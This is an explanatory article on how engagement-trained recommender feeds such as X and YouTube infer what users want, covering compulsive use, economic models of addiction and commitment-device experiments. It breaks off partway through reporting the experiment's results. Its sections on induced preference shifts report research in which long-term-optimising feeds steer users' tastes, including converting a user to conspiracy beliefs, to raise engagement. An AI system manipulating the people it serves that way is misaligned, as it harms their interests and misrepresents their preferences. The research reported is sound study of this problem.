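# Compulsive use and user preference in recommender systems trained on engagement

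## How a feed learns what its users want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, using scores predicted from data. Most people know it as the feed on social media and video sites, such as the posts that appear when someone opens X, or the homepage and "Up Next" panel on YouTube. More than five billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, *Digital addiction*, 2026). Feeds set the order of much of what they see. YouTube said in 2021 that recommendations led to more viewing on its site than either search or channel subscriptions.

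Feeds can't observe what users want directly, so they rely on records of what users do. These records include clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares and session length, which are together called engagement. Modern feeds learn to predict engagement and rank content by those predictions. This does no harm for much of people's use, since they mostly click on things that interest them. But some use is habitual, impulsive or driven by anger, and people often say, beforehand or afterwards, that they would rather do less of it. This use looks like any other in the records, so a feed that treats engagement as preference will show more of the content that prompts it. The size of this error in practice, and whether other kinds of data correct it, remain in dispute.

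### From candidates to a ranked list

X (formerly Twitter) has published an unusual amount about how it ranks posts. Its "For You" feed, as X (2026) described it in a May code release, is a good example of how such systems now work.

When a user opens the app, the system fetches that person's recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, taking those by followed accounts from a store of recent posts. For posts by everyone else, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to measure how well they match, then keeps the posts that match best. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

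The surviving posts go to a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. For each post, the model estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions. These include liking, replying, reposting, clicking, sharing and dwelling, which means stopping to look. Four others count as bad signs, namely marking the post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. X's engineers have removed every hand-engineered feature (a clue to relevance that a person chose for the model) and most of the hand-written rules of thumb, so the estimates come from patterns in past engagement.

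A short formula then combines the estimates into one number:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

Here P is the predicted probability of an action and w is its weight, which the company sets. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, which lower the scores of what X calls "content the user would likely dislike". The system then lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. A final check removes spam, deleted posts and gore.

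As the user scrolls, the app logs what happens. The log extends the history that the model takes in at the next request, and it supplies new training examples. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes, so that among posts with a predicted 10 percent chance of a like, about one in ten gets one. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which behaviour becomes data, the data train the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour. As a result, the log mostly holds responses to posts that earlier versions of the same system selected, and it contains little information about what the user would have done with a different feed.

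### Two videos and one weight

An example with invented numbers shows the role of the weights. Suppose a video site is choosing between a short guide to adjusting bicycle brakes and a long compilation of strangers arguing in car parks for the top of a viewer's homepage. The model predicts that the viewer is slightly more likely to click on the compilation and will watch it for much longer, but is more likely to like or share the guide. The predicted watch times are averages over every time the site shows each video, including when the viewer ignores it.

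| Predicted behaviour | Weight | Brake guide | Car-park arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Minutes watched | 0.1 | 2 | 6 |
| Probability of a like | 5 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a share | 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The brake guide scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 1.30. The arguments score 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.20, so the guide goes on top. Now double the weight on a minute watched, from 0.1 to 0.2, and leave everything else alone. The guide rises to 1.50 and the arguments to 1.80, and the order flips. (The tipping point is a weight of 0.125.)

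The two rankings use the same viewer and the same predictions, and differ only in how much a like counts relative to watch time. One like counts for as much as 50 minutes of watching at the first setting and 25 at the second. No amount of data about clicks and minutes can settle which rate is right, because that depends on how well each behaviour indicates what the viewer gets out of the video. Somebody at the company has to choose the rate, or choose a target that a computer can use to tune it.

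The real numbers are now partly public. In August 2026 X added its weights to the published code. Its vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, said people would be "fairly shocked" at the release, according to the TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a user copying a post's link counts for about 20 points in the post's score. A reply, a quote or a share by direct message counts for about 5, a new follow for 4, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of the action, so a rare action needs a large weight to matter. If a post has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a copied link, each adds 0.02 to its score. The weights alone therefore don't quite support Hutchinson's conclusion that the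 feed optimizes mainly for shares and much less for likes.

Companies also keep changing the weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted in 2023 about an earlier release. Mick, a user who goes through each new version of X's code with an AI model's help, put the weight of a like at 0.708 in December 2026 in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Mick also found that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 points in August to 55.72. But only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and relative to a like the penalty fell slightly, from about 86 likes to about 79. The thread also lists a weight of 0.385 for clicking into a post and staying at least ten seconds, and a weight of zero for finishing a video. If this reading is right, time spent has a fairly modest direct role in X's ranking,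 and findings about feeds that maximise watch time may not carry over to X unchanged.

Publishing a feed's weights leaves much of the system hidden. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, warned in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code is less transparent than it might seem, because a trained model now controls the selection of posts. Outsiders can see how much weight X gives a reply, but not which features of a post lead the model to predict one.

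### Why the score works as a guess about wants

The formula has no term for what the user wants, but the feed still functions as a value learner, a system that infers what someone wants from data about them and acts on the inference. It uses evidence about a person to score each available item, then shows that person the highest-scoring items. An engineer trying to serve people's wants using only their behaviour would build a similar system. The companies also describe their feeds this way. X describes engagement history as the way to find out which content is relevant to a user, and YouTube lists clicks, watch time, shares and likes among the signals of what viewers find satisfying.

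A feed gives users more of whatever raises its score, whether or not the company sincerely believes the score measures what they want. One could object that the feed only predicts behaviour, and that its owner ranks by engagement to sell advertising. The commercial motive is real and may well explain why a company chooses one set of weights over another, but it makes little difference to the person scrolling.

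A feed can accurately predict that someone will watch a video of car-park arguments for six minutes. If there is an error, it lies in the weight given to predicted watch time, which counts those six minutes in the video's favour. Better prediction cannot remove this error and may make it worse.

The positive weights rest on an assumption that economists call revealed preference, which is that a person's choices show what the person wants. Someone who buys soup at lunch every day and never touches the salad probably prefers soup, even if they say otherwise. People are often poor at describing their own tastes, and they can claim a preference without giving anything up, whereas choosing one thing means forgoing another. Behavioural data is also plentiful, because every user produces it on every visit, while few will stop to answer questions. YouTube's version of the argument is that "you wouldn't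 click on something you don't want to watch".

However, a choice shows what a person wants only if they know what they are choosing and would make the same choice on reflection. YouTube had trouble with the first condition early on.

### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

Until early 2012, YouTube picked its related and recommended videos by the number of clicks they received. Uploaders learned to win clicks with misleading titles or suggestive thumbnails, and these clicks counted even if the viewer left seconds later. Some of the best-known uploaders to do this were the "Reply Girls", who came up in a 2012 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *YouTube's "Reply Girls" and Other Irrelevant Videos*. Honest videos caused a milder form of the same problem, because a click counted in a video's favor even when the video wasn't what the viewer wanted. YouTube later gave the example of a tennis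 fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on one video after another and finds only people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

In March 2012 YouTube announced that time watched would become the main signal for recommending videos, though it would still use clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. Views immediately fell by 20 percent. Some months later, YouTube reported in a follow-up post for video makers that the time people spent watching had gone up immediately.

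These are the company's own figures, and it didn't publish its method, but a drop of that size suggests that clicks had been a poor measure of interest. The company, which ran one of the largest sites in the world, was early to admit that relying on a single behavioural signal had distorted its ranking.

With the new measure, YouTube still inferred viewers' satisfaction from their behaviour. If people watch more, the company wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". YouTube also described a commercial aim in the post. Viewers were watching four billion hours a month, but households spent several hours a day on television, and the company wanted a larger part in their lives. So the system favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next.

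Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommendations, defended the change in the WNYC Studios interview by comparing it to buying a camera. Clicks are like a salesperson's report of which model sells best, while watch time is like customers coming back to tell the shop how much they liked theirs. The comparison is fair for clicks but too generous to watch time, because minutes watched are not an opinion that viewers give afterwards. They are closer to a count of the hours a customer used the camera. Hours of use would be fairly good evidence that people are satisfied with a camera, but poor evidence that they are satisfied with a slot machine, and it is disputed which of the two a video feed resembles.

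Using watch time corrected for misleading thumbnails, because a viewer who has been tricked can leave. But it didn't help viewers who knew what they were watching, kept watching, and wished the next morning that they had gone to bed. In 2021, Goodrow wrote on YouTube's blog that "not all watchtime is equal" and admitted that he had stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. By then, YouTube had added satisfaction surveys to its training data.

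### Habit, self-control and addiction

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A reflective preference is what they would choose for themselves in advance, or endorse on looking back. Lerman argues that research on feeds too often conflates what people do, what they prefer and what they value. Lerman also argues that one person's impulsive and considered preferences can differ, a contrast that psychologists explain with two systems of thought.

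Reflective preferences also deserve some suspicion. A person who says they will watch only documentaries may be expressing an ideal, or repeating what they think a sensible adult should say. That is a reason to look for evidence that people will give something up for what they say they want, such as by spending money or accepting limits, rather than rely on their word alone.

Economists divide addiction into two parts, habit formation and self-control problems. As Allcott and colleagues define them, habit formation means that using something more today raises later use, and cutting down today lowers it. A self-control problem means that people use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Either can occur without the other. Someone who watches a piano lesson every evening, and finds each one easier to start than the last, has formed a habit they may be glad of. Someone who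 watches a series all weekend despite planning not to has had a lapse of self-control without forming a lasting habit. When both occur, the lapse raises today's use and the habit carries part of the increase into next week.

Compulsive use here means use that continues even though the person, on reflection, would prefer less. The term covers people who break their own plans to limit use and people who never made a plan but keep regretting the time they spent.

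Psychiatrists in the United States work mainly from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5). It recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, marked by persistence despite harmful consequences and by difficulty in exercising control. It does not recognise social media addiction, and researchers in different disciplines still disagree about how to define it. Allcott and colleagues point out that the features of gambling disorder correspond closely to habit formation and self-control problems. But the economic definition of addiction requires only a gap between planned and actual use, which a researcher can measure in minutes, with no impairment or clinical threshold. A person who exceeds their own plan by a quarter of an hour a day can be addicted to a small degree in the economist's sense, though no clinician would consider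 them a patient.

Habit formation makes it harder for a feed to infer what users want from what they watch. Suppose two people each watch 90 minutes of short videos a night, up from 60 a few months ago. One has discovered a subject they love. The other has tried every week to cut back to 60. If their clicks, likes and shares also match, the model has the same history for both, so it makes the same predictions and ranks the same videos first. It also counts the extra half hour as evidence that both want more.

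## Theory: why longer sessions need not mean more value

The two people who each watch 90 minutes of videos a night, one gladly and one after another failed attempt to cut back, present a problem of inference. Statisticians have a standard way of learning from people who choose imperfectly. They assume that a person tends to pick the better option but sometimes slips, and that the slips have no consistent direction. Given enough choices, the slips cancel out. The usual formula is the logit rule, which AI researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. For two options A and B it is:

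P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The number β sets how sensitive the person is to differences in value. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists derivations that support this rule. One shows that it assumes as little as possible beyond what the observed behaviour implies, and another starts from the effort people must spend to find out which option is best.

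### When slips have a direction

Suppose a feed offers a short clip and a lecture. On reflection the user would value the clip at 1 and the lecture at 3, but the clip also has an impulsive pull of 4 in the moment. With β at 1, the user chooses as if comparing 5 with 3, and picks the clip 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 88 percent of the time. From that rate, a learner that assumes unbiased slips infers that the clip is worth 2 more than the lecture, when it is actually worth 2 less.

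More data narrows the learner's confidence interval around the wrong value. After 100 choices in the same proportions, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 1.4 to 2.6. After 10,000 choices, it runs from 1.94 to 2.06, although the true difference is −2.

Assuming that the user is more error-prone doesn't help either. The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value. If the learner halves β, it has to double the difference to explain the same 88 percent, which makes the clip look even better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns AI systems trained on human comparisons, proposes varying β so that choices likely to reflect a bias carry less weight. That could work where someone knows which choices to distrust, but a record of clicks doesn't identify them.

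In an example from the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She cares about it but puts it off until the last day. The researchers ran two learners on her choices. The first assumed that she plans perfectly apart from random slips, and after six days of delay it was very confident that the paper mattered less to her than the effort of writing it. The second allowed for the possibility that she gives extra weight to the present, and it never became confident of that conclusion. When Alice finally did the work, the first learner attributed all her behavior to a high rate of random error and returned roughly to its initial guess.

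The same mistake appears with many other biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic or convinced that they controlled chance events. Because they had set these people's goals, they could check what a learner inferred. A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias did better, even when it was somewhat wrong about the bias's strength. For some biases, it learned more than it could have from a rational person. In their driving example, a rational driver makes the same manoeuvre whether they like high or low speeds, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts an ill-judged overtake, which reveals the preference.

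So biased behaviour can still be informative if the learner has a decent model of the bias. A learner that knew the clip's pull was 4 could subtract it and rank the lecture first. But a clip with a value of 1 and a pull of 4 gets as many clicks as a clip with a value of 5 and no pull, so the learner can't infer the pull from clicks alone.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful about imperfect models in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They show that one can construct tiny biases that cause huge errors, but argue that such cases are contrived. Under a condition that many ordinary biases meet (roughly, that raising an option's value never makes a person less inclined to pick it), the expected error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. This bound is reassuring when the model is nearly right. In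 the clip example the model is far off, since the noise-only rule, given the true values, predicts that the user will pick the clip 12 percent of the time.

### A model of the session that runs on

On a feed, the impulse is often to keep scrolling. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host takes this as a sign that the guest wants more and refills the bowl, but the guest may much prefer that it stay empty. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

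Their model follows a user through a stream of posts or videos. Two decision-makers share control of the user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, decides whether to open the app at all, and takes into account that system 1 will make some of the later decisions. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 remains interested.
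- W is what the user could have got from doing something else in the time an item takes.
- q is the span of the content, the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- p is its moreishness, the probability that an item pulls the user on to the next one without reflection.

While system 2 is interested, the user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted items is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each has a net value of v − W.

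At some point system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only after an item that fails to grip system 1. The overrun contains at least one item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which gives an expected length of p/(1 − p). The items in the overrun are worth nothing to system 2, and each takes up time worth W. Adding the wanted items to the overrun gives the expected net value of a visit, E[S], and its expected length, E[T]:

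E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Both formulas hold as long as E[S] is not negative. If E[S] would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away, so value and length are both zero.

Take v = 1.5 and W = 1, so that each wanted item brings a net gain of 0.5.

| Feed | p | q | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
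| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Longer span | 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 7 |

A company that sees average visits grow from 10 items to 14 might have raised the value of a visit from 5 to 7 or cut it from 5 to 1. If the company pushes moreishness past 5/6, the user quits.

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately model a company that aims only to make users happy and has no commercial motive. It goes wrong because it takes longer visits as a sign of happier users. They add that a browser plug-in working purely for the user would make the same mistake if it re-ranked the feed using only the user's activity.

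Longer visits can also be worse for the user even without impulse. Suppose p is zero and a site replaces its videos with a padded series, so that v falls from 1.5 to 1.2 while q rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Visits double to 20 items, but their value drops from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. They prove that if the feed with the longest visits is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

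Comparing long and short visits to a single feed can mislead as well. For the feed with p = 0.8 in the table, their formula for the value of a visit of a given length yields 0.5 for a single item, about −0.3 for nine items, roughly zero for 14 and more than 4 for 30. The very long visits are the best ones, because a run of 30 items is more likely to come from lasting interest than from one impulse after another. An analyst could easily conclude from this that the company should encourage long visits. Yet eliminating the feed's moreishness would shorten the average visit and raise its value from 1 to 5. (When p is larger than q, the pattern eventually reverses, and beyond some length longer visits are worth less.)

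### The content manifold

A company chooses features it can observe, such as topic, format or length, and each choice results in some combination of p, q and v, which the company cannot set directly. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold, after the mathematical term for a curve or surface. Whether maximising engagement serves users depends on the manifold's shape.

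On the simplest harmful manifold, a company can vary only moreishness, p. The feed with the longest visits then leaves the user with a value of exactly zero (Proposition 3.1 in the paper). Every increase in p lengthens visits as long as the user keeps coming, so a company seeking longer visits raises p until the user is indifferent between coming and staying away. In the example, this happens at p = 5/6. The best feed for the user has p = 0.

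Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, and Proposition 3.2 deals with this case. An item's value now rises with p, so that v = v₀ + αp, where α sets how fast it rises. Suppose W = 1 and q = 0.9 as before, with v₀ = 1.5 and α = 0.4. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, visits lengthen from 10 items to 11 and their value rises from 5 to 6. Beyond that point, visits keep getting longer but their value falls. At p = 0.75, visits last 13 items and the value is back to 5. At about p = 0.9, they last between 18 and 19 items and the value is zero.

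According to the proposition, the user is best off at some p strictly between 0 and 1, but the proof shows that this requires α to be larger than W(1 − q), which is 0.1 here. If α, the enjoyment the pull brings, is smaller than that, any moreishness makes the user worse off.

The model also predicts what the authors call "cold turkey" behaviour. As a company makes its feed more moreish, engagement climbs steadily until the user abruptly quits. Every experiment before then looks like a success. The authors think this partly explains why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

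If the value of the alternative varied between users, the break would be less sudden. Someone whose alternative is worth 1.2 per item rather than 1 would leave the example feed at about p = 0.71 instead of 0.83. A company would then see its remaining users' visits grow longer while the number of users fell. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for this combination, which a company would miss if it looked only at the people still on the site.

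On other manifolds, engagement is a good guide to value. If moreishness is zero and a company can only improve quality, which raises span and value together, then the feed with the longest visits is also the best one. A conference poster by Kleinberg and colleagues gives the example of the calculus tutorial with the most views, which might be the best tutorial. The paper proves more generally that maximising engagement loses users little value if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, values per item all lie within 0.01 of 1.5, and a visit to the best feed lasts 10 items and is worth 5. Then a visit to the feed with the longest visits is worth at least 4.7.

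A feed is usually a mixture of sources, and its p, q and v are the weighted averages of theirs. Break reminders can be treated as one of these sources. Kleinberg and colleagues model them as items with low value, low moreishness and high span. Take the moreish feed whose visits are worth 1, and suppose a break takes as long as any other item, has no value or moreishness, and doesn't reduce the user's interest. If one slot in ten is a break, the value of a visit rises to 1.3. If one in five is, it falls to 0.7, because the breaks take up too much of the user's time. On a feed with no moreishness, such breaks only lower the value of a visit.

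The number of options on the screen matters too. If each thumbnail has a 10 percent chance of catching system 1, at least one of eight will do so 57 percent of the time. More options also give system 2 better things to choose from, so the best number depends on the content. In the paper's calculations, the number that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though there is an exception.

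None of this establishes which manifold a real feed is on. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more alike across people. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore favour the content that triggers them. In the model's terms, optimisation would tend to increase moreishness before quality. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence from real feeds.

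### What the model simplifies

Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, and they don't all bias it in the same direction.

- **Items don't depend on what came before.** Every item comes from the same distribution, and the feed doesn't adapt during a visit as real ones do.
- **Interest ends all at once.** However long system 2 has been watching, the next item is equally likely to be its last. The authors also worked out a version in which value fades gradually, and found much the same behaviour.
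- **The impulse has a fixed probability.** *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) goes a step further and derives how often deliberation takes over, on the assumption that people avoid mental effort and think only when the automatic choice isn't satisfactory enough.
- **The company looks only at session length.** Real companies also record likes, shares, survey answers and return visits, some of which say more about value.
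- **Users know what a visit is worth to them.** They stay away whenever the expected value is negative, so a feed can reduce its benefit to zero but can never leave people worse off on average than they would be without it. Someone who underestimates how long they will stay could keep returning at a loss, and the model leaves such people out.
- **Users don't change.** They form no habits, and their tastes are the same after a thousand visits as before the first.

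The users in the model also make no attempt to train their feeds. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who do. In one example, someone opens a music app at work and wants calm music, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. They listen for longer if they start with the singer, so an engagement-maximising app favours offering the singer. The listener can steer the app only by turning the singer down. If choosing the singer typically leads to ten songs and choosing calm music leads to four, the listener must accept the singer less than 40 percent of the time before offering calm music produces more listening.

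Each refusal means less enjoyment now in return for better suggestions later, so it benefits only listeners who plan far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm toward their interests, while the rest end up serving its objective. Steering is harder when other users do want the singer, because the app has to distinguish between the two kinds of listener. Adding a button that lets users signal disinterest with an extra click shortens the horizon considerably, since they can then object to an item without giving it up.

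### Feeds that change the tastes they measure

If people's tastes can change, a feed can raise engagement by changing what they want as well as by supplying it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for them, or people who hold them strongly may engage more. A feed trained to maximise engagement over a long period therefore gets more of it by moving users towards such preferences. Ordinary engagement scores do not penalise this shift, and it can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

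The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes they could observe directly. They represented each taste as a direction on a circle, and most users began near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees behaved more predictably, so a feed could get more engagement from them. Tastes drifted towards whatever the users expected the feed to serve well.

One feed maximised engagement only at the next step. Another used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. The researchers then scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a feed that picked items at random.

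| Feed | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term feed got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one and would have looked better in any ordinary test. But judged by the users' original tastes, the items it led them to choose had slightly negative value. Both feeds shifted users' tastes, but the long-term feed shifted them more. Adding the other two scores to the long-term feed's training target removed most of the harm and reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

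This experiment shows that the incentive exists and that a system can find it, but not how often real feeds do. The researchers chose a setting in which a long-term feed would act on the incentive, and the users followed a formula borrowed from economics. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

If such shifts do occur, asking people whether they are satisfied becomes a weaker remedy, because someone whose tastes have shifted may say yes. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) use a mathematical model to show that users who know a feed influences them can limit the shift by consuming less, and still get some benefit from the platform.

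*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests restricting the feed itself, by capping how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in total and at any one step, from how they would have developed otherwise. That baseline is hard to define. Carroll and colleagues used a random feed, but only as a stand-in for letting a person see all the available content and choose freely from it.

### Heavy use as a consistent choice

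The models so far assume that people sometimes use more than they really want. Under an older economic theory, heavy, habitual use is not evidence of this. Becker and Murphy (1988) argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that even strong addictions are usually the result of a consistent plan. They apply the idea to alcohol and cocaine, and also to work, music, television and religion.

In the theory of rational addiction, a person's satisfaction depends on what they consume now and on a stock of past consumption, which grows with use and decays over time. Habit formation alone makes a person potentially addicted under this theory's definition. The stock makes life better if the habit is beneficial, but a harmful habit lowers the satisfaction that the same amount of consumption brings. A rational person takes this future harm into account and consumes today only if the pleasure is worth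 it.

In a simplified version, consumption rises along with the stock when:

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

Here a measures how much past use increases the appeal of using more now, and b measures how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows. σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. People who discount the future heavily are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, but someone who cares a good deal about the future can form one too. A viewer whose nightly use grew from 60 minutes to 90 may have foreseen the habit and thought it worth having. If so, it is correct to count the extra half hour as wanted.

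Becker and Murphy's theory also predicts quitting cold turkey. When past use strongly increases the appeal of using more, moderate consumption is unstable, so a small reduction leads to a further one and the person ends up abstaining. A wave of deleted accounts would therefore fit both this theory and that of Kleinberg and colleagues, so it can't be used to decide between them.

Economists have looked for a better test in cigarette sales and smoking records. *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) studied the months after an American state passed a cigarette tax increase but before it took effect. It used birth records, which covered about four million births a year, to track smoking among new mothers. Smoking fell once a state had announced an increase, before it took effect. This supports Becker and Murphy on one point, that smokers look ahead, because purely short-sighted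 smokers would not have reacted until the price went up.

However, people who look ahead may still fail to follow their plans. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model in which smokers also anticipate the future but give extra weight to the present whenever it arrives, so they plan to quit tomorrow and then don't. Its predictions of how smokers respond to prices were so similar to the rational model's that their data couldn't distinguish the two, but the policy implications were very different. In the rational model, a tax should cover only the harm smokers do to others, while in the second it should also cover some of the harm they do to themselves. Even a modest extra weight on the present raised the best tax by at least a dollar per pack.

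Smokers' responses to prices left open whether their choices are perfectly consistent over time, but many smokers try to quit and fail, and some seek out devices to restrain themselves. Both facts count against perfect consistency. A person who trusts their own future choices has no reason to pay for a limit on them, since a limit can only rule out something they might sensibly want. Researchers can apply the same test to feeds by checking whether people will accept or pay for limits on their own apps.

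Even where Becker and Murphy are right, more use need not mean a better life. They argue that stressful events such as divorce and unemployment can start an addiction. Someone who loses their job and begins watching the feed for five hours a day may be choosing sensibly among what is left. The increase shows that the feed is better than their other options, which have become worse.

### Which self counts

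Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. A critic can fairly call this a value judgement. People make plans out of duty that they would be miserable keeping, and it isn't obvious that someone's earlier resolution to read in the evening should count for more than their enjoyment of the videos.

The numbers depend on this judgement. In the feed with p = 0.8, the average visit includes four items in the overrun, which the model values at zero. If an outsider valued the momentary pleasure of each at 1, the visit would be worth 1 + 4 = 5, the same as on the feed with no moreishness. At any higher value, a visit to the moreish feed would be worth more.

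The authors' partial answer is that system 2's value v can include the fun of a silly video, and in the case covered by Proposition 3.2 some moreishness is good for the user. System 2 objects only to the part of the visit it would have skipped. Another reply doesn't depend on favouring system 2. An outsider who gave weight to both selves would still need to know how much of a visit was overrun, and session length doesn't show that. Ranking by watch time also makes a value judgement, since it gives a minute of overrun the same weight as a minute the person had planned.

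Siding with the planner has drawbacks too. In *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare*, for example, Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla (2004) argue that cigarette taxes help today's smoker, who wants restraint, but harm the same smoker later in life, who has less use for it. They suggest selling people licences when they start to smoke, a scheme designed to leave them better off at every age.

The problem is harder when the feed has produced one of the user's selves. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and, once he has changed, each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it is planning over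 more than two interactions. The paper argues that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly optimize for this kind of total.

Using Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but the same rule would lock in the views of someone who was already a believer when they first used the system. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each one either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing. They also found that the mathematics of Bob's case can equally describe a case in which the influence seems welcome, so the right answer can depend on facts about the change that the formal description leaves out. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count.

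Much compulsive use is less puzzling than Bob's case, because Bob's views before and after his conversion conflict and he has no neutral view that could settle the matter. Someone who plans to stop watching at eleven, continues until one and regrets it at breakfast made the same judgement before and after those two hours, and disagreed with it only while watching. Siding with the plan then takes a much weaker value judgement than it would if the viewer woke up glad to have stayed up.

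## Experiments that let people limit their own use

Someone who plans to stop watching at eleven but keeps going until one o'clock could use a tool that closes the app at eleven. Economists call such a tool a commitment device, a limit people place on their own future behaviour. If people ask for limits and then use the app less, the reduction roughly measures the time they would rather not have spent on it.

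The main evidence comes from an experiment that Allcott and colleagues ran between March and July 2020 and published in 2022. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phones or social media, and the final sample was 1,933 American adults with Android phones. Each installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up 153 of the 333 minutes a day that participants spent on their phones. At the start, 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly everyone else said they used them too much, and on average these people wanted to cut their use by about a third.

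The researchers then used separate lotteries to assign payments and limits, so some people got both, some got one and some got neither. A quarter of participants won the payments. For three weeks, they earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps, up to $150. They learned about the payments three weeks before that period began.

The experiment randomly gave 60 percent of participants access to time limits. They could set a daily maximum for any app, and received no reward for doing so. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit in the middle of a session. When time ran out, the app closed. Most participants could request more minutes, which they received immediately or after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, depending on the version they were randomly assigned. One version allowed no extensions.

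### Payments and habit

The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. This shows that participants valued much of their time on the apps at less than $2.50 an hour. It doesn't show whether their use was habitual, because people may cut back for money either way.

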